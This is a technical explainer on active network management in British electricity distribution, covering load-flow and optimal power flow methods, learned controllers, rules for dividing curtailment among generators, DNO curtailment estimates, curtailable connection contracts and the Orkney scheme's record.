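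The model probably overstates the size of the effect on a real feeder. It fixes the substation at 11.20 kV and allows no more than 11.25 kV elsewhere, which leaves the generators 50 V of headroom instead of the 460 V that the statutory limit would allow. The modelled wind farms also absorb no reactive power. Still, the physical effect doesn't depend on these choices, and a priority list that ignores location can waste a lot of energy where voltage is the constraint.

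### When a fixed rule is no longer enough

On a radial network, where power has only one route, the DNO can work out in advance which generators load which line. A meshed network contains loops, so power divides between several routes, and curtailing a generator can make an overload worse.

Suppose three identical lines form a triangle between a grid substation and two towns, A and B. A wind farm at A produces 12 MW more than the town uses. Two thirds of this surplus flows directly to the grid, and one third, 4 MW, flows through B. A wind farm at B has a 6 MW surplus that splits the same way, with 2 MW flowing through A. The two flows partly cancel on the line between the towns, leaving 2 MW. If a controller shuts down the wind farm at B, the flow on that line doubles to 4 MW. If the direct line from A to the grid then trips, the flow between the towns rises to 12 MW, and restarting the wind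 farm at B no longer reduces it. A fixed rule for curtailing the wind farms would therefore need a separate version for every arrangement of the switches.

The more general method is a load flow, which calculates the voltage at every node and the current in every line from the power entering and leaving the network. At each node *n*, the voltages must satisfy

*P*ₙ + j*Q*ₙ = *V*ₙ × (Σ *Y*ₙₘ*V*ₘ)*

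The voltages *V* are complex numbers that represent both size and timing, and j is the square root of −1. The admittances *Y* describe how easily current flows between nodes. The sum over all nodes *m* gives the current entering at *n*, and the star reverses the sign of that current's imaginary part. The equations are non-linear because power is the product of voltage and current, and the current itself depends on the unknown voltages. The software starts from a guess and improves it until the calculation converges, meaning that the calculated and specified powers agree closely enough.

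In real time, the software doesn't know all the powers either. State estimation fills the gaps by finding the set of voltages that best fits the available measurements. It usually minimises

Σ ((measured value − calculated value) ÷ expected error)²

For example, a meter at a substation reads 5.0 MW leaving, and meters on the two branches beyond it read 3.2 and 2.1 MW, a total of 5.3 MW. If all three meters are equally accurate and losses are negligible, the best estimate is 5.1 MW leaving, with 3.1 and 2.0 MW on the branches. With more measurements than unknowns, the estimator can also detect a reading that disagrees badly with the rest.

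Distribution networks usually have too few measurements. Many smaller substations send no live data, so the DNO substitutes estimates of demand based on past consumption. According to slides on control-room data published by ICMS, a mathematics institute in Edinburgh, too little metering on DNO networks is a reason why state estimators have difficulty converging. The slides also report that 32 people manage real-time data to keep a network model up to date, and that entering a full substation takes about two and a half hours.

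The calculation can be very quick with good instruments. In *A Composable Method for Real-Time Control of Active Distribution Networks*, Bernstein, Reyes-Chamorro and colleagues (2014) propose issuing new power setpoints every 100 milliseconds, based on measurements that arrive every 20 milliseconds. They argue that optimising every device centrally soon becomes unmanageable as networks grow. In their design, each generator, battery or local network reports the range of setpoints it can accept, how undesirable each point in that range would be, and how far its actual output might differ from the setpoint it is given. A higher-level controller can then treat a whole district as one device.

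### The optimisation problem

A load flow gives the consequences of a particular set of outputs. Optimal power flow (OPF) searches for the best set. For an ANM system, the basic problem is:

- minimise the total curtailed energy, Σ (available output − setpoint) × time;
- satisfy the load-flow equations at every node;
- keep the current in every line and transformer at or below its limit;
- keep the voltage at every node between its minimum and maximum;
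- keep every setpoint between zero and the generator's available output.

The designer can add tap positions, reactive power, or weights on the generators that reproduce a contractual order of curtailment. If a scheme curtails in advance, the same limits must also hold after any one circuit is lost.

The solver optimises only the stated objective, which can produce odd results. Gill and colleagues warn that if the objective is only to maximise the use of renewable energy, the solver will overuse a battery, because energy lost in charging and discharging counts as used. Sharing the cuts evenly can also increase total curtailment. In *ANOCA*, Badmus and Pandey (2024) simulated rooftop solar on a meshed network with 1,420 nodes. Minimising the largest cut to any household's output led to about 20 times as much curtailment as minimising the total, presumably because many households were in places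 where a cut did little to relieve the constraint.

The full equations are hard to solve, so many designs simplify them. A linear model, for instance, assumes that small changes in power produce proportional changes in flow and voltage. Such models are fast, but Badmus and Pandey point out that they are least reliable close to the limits, which is where a curtailment scheme operates. A solution that meets every limit in the simplified model can break one on the actual network. Their method keeps the full equations and adjusts transformer taps before it curtails any generator.

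Batteries and flexible demand link each period to the next, because charging now leaves less room to charge later. Gill and colleagues modelled a network loosely based on Shetland over one day in quarter-hour steps, with two new wind farms, a battery and storage heaters. They advise against using the resulting schedule directly in operation, because it assumes perfect forecasts. Near the wind speed at which turbines shut down for safety, a forecast error of 2 metres per second can make a wind farm's predicted output wrong by its entire capacity.

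### When the solver does not converge

A solver can fail because no solution exists, for example if generators outside the scheme overload a line by themselves. It can also fail to find a solution that exists, or run out of time. Less seriously, it can return a solution that respects every limit but curtails more than necessary, because the full problem can have several local optima.

King's version of an OPF controller has two checks against bad calculations. It first runs a load flow and compares the calculated flows with the measured ones. It then issues new setpoints only if the solver has found a solution. Otherwise the cycle ends and the old setpoints remain, which is safe only as long as wind and demand haven't changed much. A live scheme needs a separate fallback for when the solver finds no solution, such as preset outputs. Large transmission operators also face this difficulty.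 *Robust Optimal Power Flow* (Fleuren, 2025) examines convergence problems with TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator.

Gemine and colleagues show how quickly the difficulty can grow. They simulated networks of 5, 33 and 77 nodes, with wind farms to curtail and customers who could shift their demand. Every 15 minutes of simulated time, the controller planned two and a half hours ahead using one or three possible futures, and had ten minutes to find a solution. If the solver ran out of time, the controller used the best workable solution found. If there was none, the researchers counted the whole three-day run as a failure.

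On the 5-node network, the full equations could usually be solved quickly, although the worst cases reached the time limit. On the 33-node network, runs often reached the time limit, and in the two most complex set-ups they failed. With 77 nodes and three possible futures, every run using the full equations failed. A linear version remained manageable on all three networks but tended to curtail generators more. Another simplification sometimes led to breaches of the network's limits. The tests involved solving more than a million problems and took about 1,122 days of computing time, spread over 128 processor cores.

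OPF may still suit simple curtailment despite these failures. Much of the difficulty came from yes-or-no decisions about flexible customers, linked across ten time steps and several possible futures. A controller that only curtails wind farms for the next few minutes has a far smaller problem to solve. Convergence didn't guarantee safety, though. In one run, the solver found an answer but a line still exceeded its limit, because none of the three futures was close enough to what happened.

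### AuRA-NMS and the choice of algorithm

The main British attempt to build a general controller of this kind was AuRA-NMS, the Autonomous Regional Active Network Management System. The public funding agency UKRI names Imperial College London as the lead in its project record, *AURA-NMS*. Kane and Ault count seven universities, two DNOs and the equipment maker ABB as partners. *AuRA-NMS* (2010) identifies the DNOs as EDF Energy and SP Energy Networks. The partners wanted software that could restore supplies after a fault, control voltage and manage power flows on a network of any shape.

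Researchers developed two methods for managing power flows. Dolan, Davidson and colleagues describe the first in *Distribution power flow management utilising an online optimal power flow technique*. They ran optimal power flow (OPF), which engineers had long used for planning, online to correct overloads as they occurred. The second method, constraint programming, comes from artificial intelligence research. It allows each generator only a few output levels and searches the combinations for one that satisfies all the rules, checking each candidate with a load flow calculation. Designers can enter rules from connection contracts directly, without translating them into artificial costs.

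The weakness of constraint programming is the number of combinations it may have to check. King gives the worst case as *k* to the power *n* for *n* generators with *k* levels each. With five levels, five generators have 3,125 combinations and ten have about 9.8 million. Using fewer levels speeds up the search but makes the cuts coarser. King's version uses levels of 0, 50 and 100% of rated output, so a wind farm that needs to reduce its output by 5% may have to reduce it by half.

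*The use of constraint programming for the autonomous management of power flows* reports a test on commercially available substation computers connected to a real-time simulator. Although the network was simulated, this is stronger evidence than a desktop study because the software had to run on equipment that a DNO could install.

King later compared both AuRA-NMS methods with three simpler ones based on sensitivity factors. Two of the simpler methods find the most overloaded line, calculate a cut in generation, run a load flow to check the result and repeat up to ten times. The tests covered an 11 kV radial network, a 33 kV meshed one and two standard test systems with 14 and 57 nodes. King left out Currie's trim-and-trip method, partly because it appeared to work only on radial networks.

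No algorithm was the most effective in every condition. Choosing the best one for each condition could have improved results on every network except the radial one. This fits the argument for fixed rules, which is that more sophisticated calculation helps less where power has only one route out.

King then trained machine-learning models to choose an algorithm based on measurements of the network. The models performed significantly better than any single algorithm used alone, and some matched the best possible choice. Such a model can only choose an algorithm that engineers have already written, but it could still choose one that fails to clear an overload.

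### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning goes further and lets the software work out its own control rule. It tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each, and gradually favours those that score well. Henry and Ernst (2021), in *Gym-ANM*, created a set of simulated networks for this purpose. Their first test network has six nodes, three loads, household solar panels, a wind farm and a battery. Every 15 minutes the controller sets the generators' maximum output, the battery's power and the reactive power of each. The score for each step is

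−(energy lost + 1,000 × penalty for exceeding network limits)

The energy lost includes curtailed generation. The simulated day has a windy night with little demand, morning and evening peaks when electric cars charge, and a sunny, windy afternoon. A good controller stores surplus wind energy at night so that the battery can relieve an overloaded line in the morning.

Henry and Ernst trained two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, for three million steps each, or about 86 years of simulated operation. They compared the algorithms with two conventional controllers that repeatedly solve a simplified OPF over several future steps. One controller had perfect forecasts, and the other assumed that demand and available generation would stay constant. A score closer to zero is better.

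| Controller | Average score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| OPF with perfect forecasts | −14.7 | 62 ms |
| SAC (learned) | −56.1 | 0.5 ms |
| PPO (learned) | −93.6 | 0.5 ms |
| OPF assuming no change | −129.1 | 32 ms |

Both learned controllers beat the conventional controller that had no forecasts, but the test favours them. Every simulated day is identical, so they could learn when the cars would arrive, while that conventional controller assumed that nothing would change. A forecast that repeated the previous day would have been perfect. The best conventional controller is therefore the fairer comparison, and it lost about a quarter as many points as SAC. SAC's results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26.8.

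The learned controllers decide about 60 to 130 times faster, but this hardly matters when a wind farm takes 30 seconds to respond. Speed could matter more on networks where OPF takes minutes, as it did for Gemine and colleagues. A six-node test can't show whether the learned controllers would still perform well on such networks.

The treatment of limits is a bigger obstacle to live use. In OPF, any valid answer must meet the limits, at least in the model. In Gym-ANM, the simulator lets the controller overload a line but deducts points for it. Henry and Ernst acknowledge that even the best possible policy under this scoring might sometimes break a limit. They expect a large penalty to keep the breaches small, and suggest setting stricter limits in training than the real network has. That would work like an operating margin, and would presumably lose some energy in the same way. The conventional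 controller also benefited from a margin, because its simplified equations were slightly wrong. With perfect forecasts, its score improved from −29.1 to −14.7 when it aimed for 94% of the limits.

A DNO could also run a load flow to check each learned order before sending it, and apply a fixed rule if the order fails. Some of the sensitivity-factor methods King reviews already check their cuts this way. The check would catch an order that overloads a line in the model. The DNO would still need an accurate model and enough measurements, and obtaining these is also the main practical difficulty with OPF.

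Henry and Ernst offer the software for research and teaching. Their controllers and King's selectors ran only on simulated networks, so neither project is evidence that any DNO today lets a learned controller issue curtailment orders. NGED's standard for its live schemes provides for tables, formulas and load-flow calculations.

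## Which generator is cut first, and how much it loses

When several generators load the same line, the controller needs a rule for dividing the cut among them. Their connection contracts set this rule, which British engineers call the principle of access. Any rule that removes enough power will protect the line, but the rules differ in how much energy they waste, whose income they reduce, and how easily the next developer can borrow money.

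### Five rules and one overload

Andoni, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic modeling of curtailment rules and network investments with distributed generation*, list eight possible rules, of which five matter most here. Under last in, first off (LIFO), the generator that joined the queue most recently gives way first. Under pro rata, every generator takes a share in proportion to its capacity or its current output. Under a rota, they take turns. Under greatest technical benefit, the controller picks the generator with the highest sensitivity factor, because a megawatt cut there takes the most off the line. In a market, generators name a price for reducing output and the DNO accepts the cheapest offer. (The other three rules pick the plant with the highest carbon emissions, the largest generator, or the one most likely to respond.)

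Suppose three 5 MW generators, A, B and C, joined in that order and are all at full output. Their sensitivity factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the controller must reduce the flow on the line by 2 MW.

| Rule | Cut at A | Cut at B | Cut at C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFO | 0 | 0 | 5 MW | 5 MW |
| Rota (average of three events) | 0.7 MW | 1.3 MW | 1.7 MW | 3.7 MW |
| Pro rata | 1.05 MW | 1.05 MW | 1.05 MW | 3.2 MW |
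| Greatest technical benefit | 2 MW | 0 | 0 | 2 MW |
| Market, with equal prices | 2 MW | 0 | 0 | 2 MW |

LIFO wastes the most energy because C is both the newest generator and the least effective one. If the three had joined in the opposite order, LIFO would cut A by 2 MW and waste no more than the best rule. The extra waste grows with the overload. To remove a 3 MW overload in the original order, the controller has to shut C down and cut B by 2 MW, a total of 7 MW, whereas cutting A alone would take 3 MW.

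Cutting the most effective generator wastes less energy, but A then takes all the curtailment because of its location on the network, even though it connected first. A developer in A's position would probably see this as unfair, and a bank might not lend to the project.

A market could save the same energy and pay A for its loss. If all three ask £50 per megawatt-hour, relieving the line for an hour costs £100 at A, £200 at B and £250 at C. The difficulty is weak competition, because many constraint points have only a few generators behind them. Here, A could raise its price to almost £100 per megawatt-hour before B undercut it. Andoni and colleagues consider markets better suited to transmission than to distribution, where someone would first have to develop the market. A smaller change would keep LIFO and let generators trade places. If a megawatt-hour is worth £50 to each, C loses £250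 an hour by shutting down, while A would lose £100 by cutting 2 MW. Both would be better off if C paid A anything between £100 and £250 an hour to take its place.

The rota is simple, but it ignores size, so a small generator may lose its entire output in a turn where a large one would lose only a fraction. Pro rata avoids this by cutting every generator at every event, but this makes interruptions more frequent and may require turbines whose output can vary smoothly. Andoni and colleagues propose a compromise called fractional round robin. Each generator takes turns in proportion to its capacity, so a 7 MW generator takes seven turns for every two that a 2 MW generator takes. In their simulation of one year with three wind farms, each farm's share of the loss was close to its share under pro rata, with far fewer interruptions.

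### Why lenders prefer LIFO

A bank that lends to a wind farm wants to know how much energy the farm will sell over the life of the loan. Under LIFO, generators that join later don't affect how much existing ones are curtailed, as long as they all load the same constraint points. According to Andoni and colleagues, the DNO SSE chose LIFO for Orkney and Shetland because it was transparent, simple, and left existing generators unaffected.

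The invented district from the first section shows how much this protection matters. A new 10 MW wind farm there loses 14% of its energy. If a second 10 MW wind farm connects, total curtailment rises from about 4,500 to 17,500 megawatt-hours a year.

| | Loss at first new wind farm | Loss at second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second connects | 14% | – |
| Both connected, LIFO | 14% | 41% |
| Both connected, pro rata | 28% | 28% |

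Under pro rata curtailment, the first wind farm's loss doubles because of somebody else's decision. The wind farm's owner could ask for a cap on how much generation may join, but the DNO would then have to turn later applicants away.

LIFO does not protect generators against a fall in local demand, such as when a factory closes. It also curtails the newest generator most. In the simulation by Andoni and colleagues, the last of three wind farms to connect lost 67.4% of its output under LIFO. That was a severe case, with 12 MW of wind farms serving a constant demand of 6 MW, no export, and wind that rose and fell together at all three sites. Total curtailment fell when the wind varied more independently between sites.

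### How the rule affects investment

Suppose the second wind farm breaks even if it loses 30% of its energy. Its developer would build it under pro rata, where it loses 28%, but not under LIFO, where it loses 41%. Citing their earlier work, Andoni and colleagues similarly argue that sharing curtailment fairly maximises the capacity that developers build in one place.

More capacity isn't necessarily better, though. In the example, the second wind farm raises the district's annual sales by about 18,500 megawatt-hours under either rule. Under pro rata it sells about 22,800, including 4,300 that the first wind farm would otherwise have sold. If it needs to sell 22,000 to cover its costs, it makes a profit even though the district's extra energy is worth less than the wind farm cost to build. LIFO makes the newcomer bear all the extra curtailment, which is a reasonable argument for the rule where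 sensitivity factors are similar. The argument is weaker where they differ widely, as with A, B and C, because a newcomer with a low factor may lose far more energy than it adds to the line.

Andoni and colleagues also studied how sharing curtailment might affect private investment in a new line. Their case was the Kintyre peninsula in western Scotland, where developers had built or started three separate lines, each for a single project. In the model, one investor builds a 150 MW line and a wind farm, and lets local generators use the line for a fee. The profits over the life of the project are:

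- line investor: (*E*₁ − *C*₁) × *p* − *E*₁ × *c*₁ + (*E*₂ − *C*₂) × *f* − *T*
- local generators: (*E*₂ − *C*₂) × (*p* − *f*) − *E*₂ × *c*₂

For each side, *E* is the energy it could produce, *C* is the part lost to curtailment, and *c* is the cost of each megawatt-hour it could produce. *p* is the price of electricity, *f* is the fee, and *T* is the cost of the line. Both sides lose the same percentage of their energy, so *C*₁ depends on how much the local generators build as well as on the investor's own wind farm.

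This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The researchers solved it backwards, by finding the local generators' most profitable response to each size of wind farm the investor might build, then choosing the size that was most profitable for the investor. They tried capacities up to 415 MW on each side in half-megawatt steps, using about 145,000 hours of wind records from two weather stations. With electricity at £74.30 per megawatt-hour, both sides could profit if the fee was between 15% and 75% of the price (roughly £11 to £56). A lower fee didn't cover the cost of the line, and with a higher one the local generators built nothing.

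The range depends on the assumed costs, and the model uses scaled-down average national demand instead of a local record. More importantly for the choice of rule, Andoni and colleagues solved the game only for shared curtailment, not for LIFO, so a DNO can't use the result to estimate how much investment LIFO would discourage.

### Nested constraints

A generator often loads more than one constraint point. For example, a wind farm may feed a 33 kV line that shares a transformer with several other lines, so both the line and the transformer limit its output. Engineers call such limits nested.

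In this example, four 10 MW generators, numbered in the order they joined, are at full output with no local demand. Generators 1 and 3 feed a 33 kV line that can carry 12 MW, so the line is 8 MW over its limit. All four feed a 132 kV transformer that can carry 25 MW, so the transformer is 15 MW over. The table gives each generator's output under LIFO if the controller deals with the line first, if it deals with the transformer first, and if the DNO has reinforced the line to carry 20 MW.

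| Generator | Feeds the 33 kV line? | Line first | Transformer first | After reinforcing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 2 | No | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 3 | Yes | 2 MW | 2 MW | 5 MW |
| 4 | No | 3 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 25 MW | 22 MW | 25 MW |

If the controller starts with the line, it cuts generator 3 by 8 MW. This also relieves the transformer, so the controller only has to cut generator 4 by 7 MW. If it starts with the transformer, it shuts down generator 4 and cuts generator 3 by 5 MW. The line is then still 3 MW over its limit, so the controller cuts generator 3 again. This leaves 3 MW of transformer capacity unused until the controller releases generator 4.

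Although generator 3 joined earlier, it also ends up with less output than generator 4 in the first case, because LIFO applies separately at each constraint point and generator 4 doesn't load the line. A developer therefore needs to know both its place in the queue and which constraints lie between its site and the grid.

Reinforcing the line would give generator 3 another 3 MW and take 3 MW from generator 4. The district would export no more, because the transformer would still be at capacity. National Grid's *NGED Curtailment Estimator Guidance* (2026) warns customers that upgrading a 33 kV circuit may expose a 132 kV limit that the 33 kV limit had masked.

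### How a DNO forecasts curtailment

Before accepting a connection, a developer needs an estimate of the energy it will lose. NGED produces one by simulating LIFO for every half-hour of a year, in six steps:

1. It looks for branches (lines and transformers) that the queue could affect, keeping those on which at least one site has a sensitivity factor of 5% or more.
2. For each of these branches, it lists the sites that contribute 2% or more.
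3. It multiplies each generator's capacity by a half-hourly profile for its fuel type, or by a profile specific to the site, and caps the total at the site's export capacity.
4. It multiplies these outputs by the sensitivity factors, adds them to the past loading of each branch, and compares the result with the limit for the season. The limit already leaves room for the loss of another circuit.
5. It sorts the overloads by voltage, lowest first, and then by severity. A small local transformer at 110% of its limit comes before a 132 kV circuit at 140%.
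6. It clears the first overload by cutting the listed sites in LIFO order, recalculates the flows, and repeats until no removable overload remains.

Some branches are over their limit before the software adds any of the queue's output. The simulation reports these overloads but can't remove them.

The 2% threshold is low. Shutting down a 10 MW wind farm with a sensitivity factor of 0.02 reduces the flow on a branch by only 0.2 MW, yet LIFO would require the shutdown if that wind farm were the newest on the list. A higher threshold would reduce the energy lost to curtailment but move some of the cuts to older generators.

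The "newest" generator is the one last in the queue of applications, regardless of when it was built. For NGED, a generator's place in the queue depends partly on when the national system operator accepted its application.

National Grid includes a sample report for a site near the Chesterfield network, with 16.8 MW of wind, a 10 MW battery and an export capacity of 16.8 MW. The site's estimated exports are 147,563 MWh a year before curtailment and 123,075 MWh after it, a loss of 16.6%. The first figure is based on a capacity factor of 100%, which means exporting at full capacity in every hour of the year. No wind farm does that, and the battery can't make up the difference because it has to charge. The 16.6% is therefore closer to the share of export capacity that the site can't use than to the share of its energy that it would lose. A real wind farm could lose a larger percentage if its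 windy hours were the same as its neighbours', or a smaller one if the line was mostly full of solar power at midday.

The report also breaks the loss down by month and time of day and lists the five constraints that cause most of it. These details may help a developer more than the overall figure. For example, a battery owner can plan to charge when the line is full.

### What the estimates leave out

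NGED's simulation underestimates curtailment because it assumes every circuit is in service and leaves out cuts that come from systems other than ANM. Repairs and upgrades take circuits out for days or weeks, and curtailment can be heavy during that time.

Other assumptions make curtailment estimates too high. SP Energy Networks' *Guidance to Technical Limits Curtailment Assessment* (2024), which covers limits at the boundary with the transmission grid, assumes that every generator ahead in the queue will connect, although some usually drop out. The guidance also takes 10% off the limit as a safety margin, which raises the estimate further.

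DNOs also differ in how they measure curtailment. SSEN's *Curtailment methodology for technical limits* counts the half-hours in which the forecast flow exceeds the limit, and gives the total in hours and as a percentage of the year. A half-hour with an excess of 0.1 MW counts the same as one with an excess of 10 MW. Developers can't directly compare this percentage of time with NGED's percentage, which measures energy.

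Published comparisons of estimated curtailment with generators' later losses seem to be rare. UK Power Networks' *Curtailment events site specific* provides some of the data needed for one. It records curtailment by site and separates cuts due to a full network from those with other causes, such as failed communications. But it measures lost access, which is the reduction in permitted output multiplied by its duration. If the controller limits a 10 MW wind farm to 4 MW for two hours, the record shows 12 megawatt-hours, even if the wind was too light for the farm to produce more than 3 MW and it therefore lost nothing. Testing an estimate would also require the wind farm's available output for those hours.

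National Grid Electricity Distribution and UK Power Networks' *Curtailment Reports Consultation 2023* (2023) acknowledges some of these weaknesses, describing the two DNOs' assumptions about future demand and generation as oversimplified. The companies proposed to publish the data and tools so that customers could run their own studies, and to sell more detailed studies for about £5,000 to £10,000. A developer could then test, for instance, what happens if half the projects ahead in the queue are never built.

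### A limit in hours

A curtailment estimate carries no guarantee, so the generator bears the loss if the estimate is too low. Ofgem (2014), the energy regulator, described this arrangement as one extreme in a presentation on sharing risk. It also described an alternative in which the DNO could curtail up to a limit and would have to pay a guaranteed price for any curtailment beyond that.

Britain adopted a version of that alternative in 2023. The Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement (DCUSA) is a contract that binds electricity distributors, suppliers and generators. Ofgem's *Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement (DCUSA) DCP404* (2022) approved a new part of it, Schedule 2D, which took effect on 1 April. Schedule 2D creates the curtailable connection, which has a limit on curtailment and an agreed end date. The older flexible connection has no such limit, and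 NGED still offers both.

A DNO may offer a curtailable connection only where the network needs reinforcement, and must tell the customer what a connection without curtailment would cost. Households and other small users can't have a curtailable connection. The DNO has to make reasonable efforts to keep curtailment within the limit, for example by paying other customers to change their output or demand. If curtailment exceeds the limit, the DNO pays the generator a set price for the excess. Ofgem required this price to be markedly higher than what DNOs pay for flexibility under contract, so that breaching the limit never costs less than buying flexibility. The end date for curtailment gives the DNO another reason to build the missing capacity, although it can move the date in limited circumstances and with notice.

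To set the limit, the DNO starts with a year's load on the equipment that needs reinforcing. It adds the capacity of the new connection and of other offers, both accepted and outstanding, and scales the result for the chance that some never go ahead. It also applies a 95% threshold to allow for growth in load. Some respondents to the consultation called that figure arbitrary, but Ofgem accepted it and asked the industry to monitor how well the limits work.

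The official spreadsheet is cruder than NGED's simulation. According to National Grid Electricity Distribution and UK Power Networks, it allows only one rating for each piece of equipment, so it ignores the extra capacity that lines have in cold weather. It isn't designed for voltage constraints. It also treats earlier generators as a constant load on the network, although their output varies and the ANM system may curtail them too. This probably makes the limit too generous to the DNO, since it predicts more congested hours than will occur. The spreadsheet also assumes an intact network, which favours the generator because extra curtailment during repairs uses up the allowance sooner. National Grid explains that the limit reflects only the worst single constraint, whereas NGED's estimate covers them all.

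A limit in hours protects a wind farm less than it appears to. Electricity North West gives an example of 4,000 hours of curtailment out of the 8,760 in a year. In the invented district, the windiest 4,000 hours yield about four fifths of a wind farm's annual energy, so a wind farm shut down in all of them would lose most of its income before the DNO owed it anything. That is very unlikely, but curtailment falls mainly in windy hours, so a lender still needs the estimate in megawatt-hours to judge the project. UK Power Networks' *Curtailment Assessment Methodology and Assumptions* (2024) gives customers a contractual cap in hours and, separately, an expected loss in kilowatt-hours.

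Schedule 2D also excludes faults that cut off the customer's supply altogether, and curtailment due to constraints on the transmission network. A solar park may therefore have a guaranteed limit on curtailment when a 33 kV line is full but none when a transformer at the edge of the national grid is full, although both orders come through the same control panel at its gate.

An end date makes little sense for connections whose holders have chosen permanent curtailment over reinforcement. A proposal, DCP 442, would class these connections as flexible instead of curtailable (DCUSA, 2024). A generator that accepted permanent curtailment would then have an estimate of its losses but no contractual limit on them. The working group was still drafting its consultation in July 2025 (DCUSA, 2025).

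## The Orkney scheme and its record since 2009

Orkney has relied on ANM for longer than any other part of Britain. *Policy, niches and diffusion in UK smart grid innovation* (Owaineh, Leach and colleagues, 2015) reports that its network has 11,500 customers, whose combined demand ranges from 8 to 31 MW. Two 33 kV submarine cables link the islands to the Scottish mainland, and each can carry 20 MW in either direction. Both join the grid at Thurso South in Caithness, according to SSEN's *Orkney Connection Options* (2023).

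Under the planning rule from the first section, firm generation is limited to what the islands can always use or export with one cable out of service, which is 8 + 20 = 28 MW. With both cables working, this rises to 48 MW, so another 20 MW can run as long as it trips when a cable fails. At peak demand the islands can use or export 31 + 40 = 71 MW, which leaves room for about 23 MW more, but only when demand is high or the other generators are below full output.

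SSEN's planning limits may differ from these sums, but Owaineh and colleagues describe the same three classes of generator. SSEN built the ANM scheme for the generators whose output the controller adjusts in real time.

### Zones within zones

SSEN divides the network into zones. The Core Zone contains the connection to the mainland, and every other zone lies behind it. Zone 1 covers the islands of Rousay, Egilsay, Wyre, Westray, Papa Westray and Eday, along with a corner of Orkney's largest island. Both the lines out of the zone and the mainland cables limit how much power a wind turbine there can export. The zones also let the engineers test the system on a small part of the network before extending it.

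The public can follow the scheme on a live web page. SSEN marks a zone amber when the controller is curtailing any generator there and red when it has stopped one. Separate columns show failures of SSEN's own equipment and possible communication problems at the generators' sites. The page also shows when SSEN's control room has switched off a zone or the whole scheme.

### Six years from study to operation

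The work began in June 2003 with a ten-month study of how automatic control could allow more generators to connect to the Orkney network. The Department of Trade and Industry paid £116,100 for the study, half of which went to the University of Strathclyde. The researchers defined the problem, wrote the control algorithms and produced an outline design.

In 2005 SSEN applied to the regulator, Ofgem, to make Orkney a Registered Power Zone, a status that brought funding for new ways of connecting generators. The wind farm trial described earlier followed in 2006. The Strathclyde researchers refined the zones and thresholds under two further contracts, which ran to August 2008. The university then set up a company, Smarter Grid Solutions, to supply the technology, and the first generators connected under the scheme in 2009.

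Kane and Ault attribute the six years to detailed modelling of the generators, extensive testing, and outside causes such as planning consent and construction. Some of the modelling was financial, and Owaineh and colleagues say the project's main innovations included curtailment forecasts that developers could show their lenders. They also credit Ofgem with helping the parties agree on an order of curtailment that the generators accepted as fair.

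Much of the published evidence about the Orkney scheme comes from organisations with a stake in its success. The university licensed its patents to Smarter Grid Solutions, and SSE's venture capital arm invested in the company. These interests are a reason to check the headline figures, though they don't cast doubt on the measurements.

### How much generation connected?

SSEN puts the renewable generation that ANM allowed onto the full network at 21.8 MW. By 2012 the ANM scheme had reached its own limit, and SSEN stopped accepting anything larger than a single installation of 3.68 kW per phase, about the size of a household's rooftop solar panels. Other sources give different totals:

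| Source | Period or date | Generators | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Strathclyde | 2009–2013 | 10 wind farms | 17 MW |
| University of Strathclyde | 2009–2013 | 18 wind farm developments | 25.91 MW |
| SSEN | 2018 | 23 ANM customers | – |
| SSEN | May 2023 | – | 21.8 MW |

The first two rows come from the same document, and both are supposed to describe generation that had connected. The document's list of supporting evidence refers to 17 MW connected and more than 20 MW planned, so the larger figure probably includes projects not yet built. That would also explain how a scheme with 17 MW running in 2013 could have been full in 2012, because SSEN has to reserve capacity for every project it has accepted, even those not yet built.

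The later figures are roughly consistent, since 21.8 MW divided among 23 customers averages 0.95 MW each, close to the 900 kW of a typical community turbine on the islands. But SSEN published the two figures about five years apart, so they may not describe the same generators. If the 25.91 MW included planned projects, the final total of 21.8 MW implies that some were never built or were smaller than planned.

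Orkney also has many small generators that the ANM scheme doesn't control. Compton and Hull, in *Heat Smart Orkney (HSO) Project*, estimate that small-scale wind produces about 19 gigawatt-hours a year, compared with 161 from large turbines. Single household installations can still connect without a network study. Each one leaves slightly less capacity for the ANM generators, even though they connected first, because the controller can curtail only the generators in the scheme.

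In July 2020, SSEN improved the ANM system enough to release some more capacity. The amount available to each applicant depended on the location, the mix of generation and the export restrictions at the time. By May 2023, applicants with larger generators could either ask SSEN for a meeting to find out whether an ANM connection was possible, or apply for an ordinary connection and wait for a new transmission link to the mainland.

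### What the generators lost

The most detailed published figures on losses are for one 900 kW turbine. The development trust for Rousay, Egilsay and Wyre, three islands with about 260 residents, oversaw its commissioning in 2011. Under LIFO, the scheme curtailed the turbine before older generators. In the financial year 2016–17 it lost about 700 megawatt-hours, or 30% of its production. Compton and Hull value the loss at £110,000, or more than £400 per resident.

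Compton and Hull also state that the turbine's curtailment averaged about 80 megawatt-hours a year from 2016 to 2019. This seems to contradict the larger figure, probably because it covers only the energy lost when the controller partly reduced the turbine's output, which they call marginal curtailment, and leaves out complete shutdowns. They give the marginal loss as 93 megawatt-hours in 2018 and 40 in 2019, which is consistent with that average.

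The time spent in each state supports this reading. Over those two years the turbine was shut down for about three and a half times as long as it was trimmed. In 2018 it was trimmed for about 4% of the time, so it must have been shut down for about 14%, or 1,200 hours. If it would have averaged 500 kW in those hours, it lost another 600 megawatt-hours, which brings the total close to the loss reported for 2016–17.

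In 2019 the Rousay turbine was curtailed for only about half as much time as in 2018, although the network had not improved. Other generators in Zone 1 were out of service for planned maintenance in the first half of the year, and the turbine used the capacity they left free. Its income therefore depends on other generators' maintenance schedules as well as on the wind.

Losses on this scale matter more to a community trust than to a company with many wind farms. Several Orkney trusts each borrowed to build a single turbine, and Compton and Hull warn that in the worst case the trusts could struggle to repay the loans. The surplus was also meant to pay for local needs in a place where more than half of households spend over a tenth of their income on fuel.

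The Rousay turbine isn't representative of the whole scheme, because generators near the front of the queue lose much less output. An overall figure is harder to find. SSEN's public dataset *Orkney Active Network Management* (2023) gives half-hourly generation from 2016 to 2024 for the ANM generators and for Orkney as a whole, but it doesn't include the output lost to curtailment.

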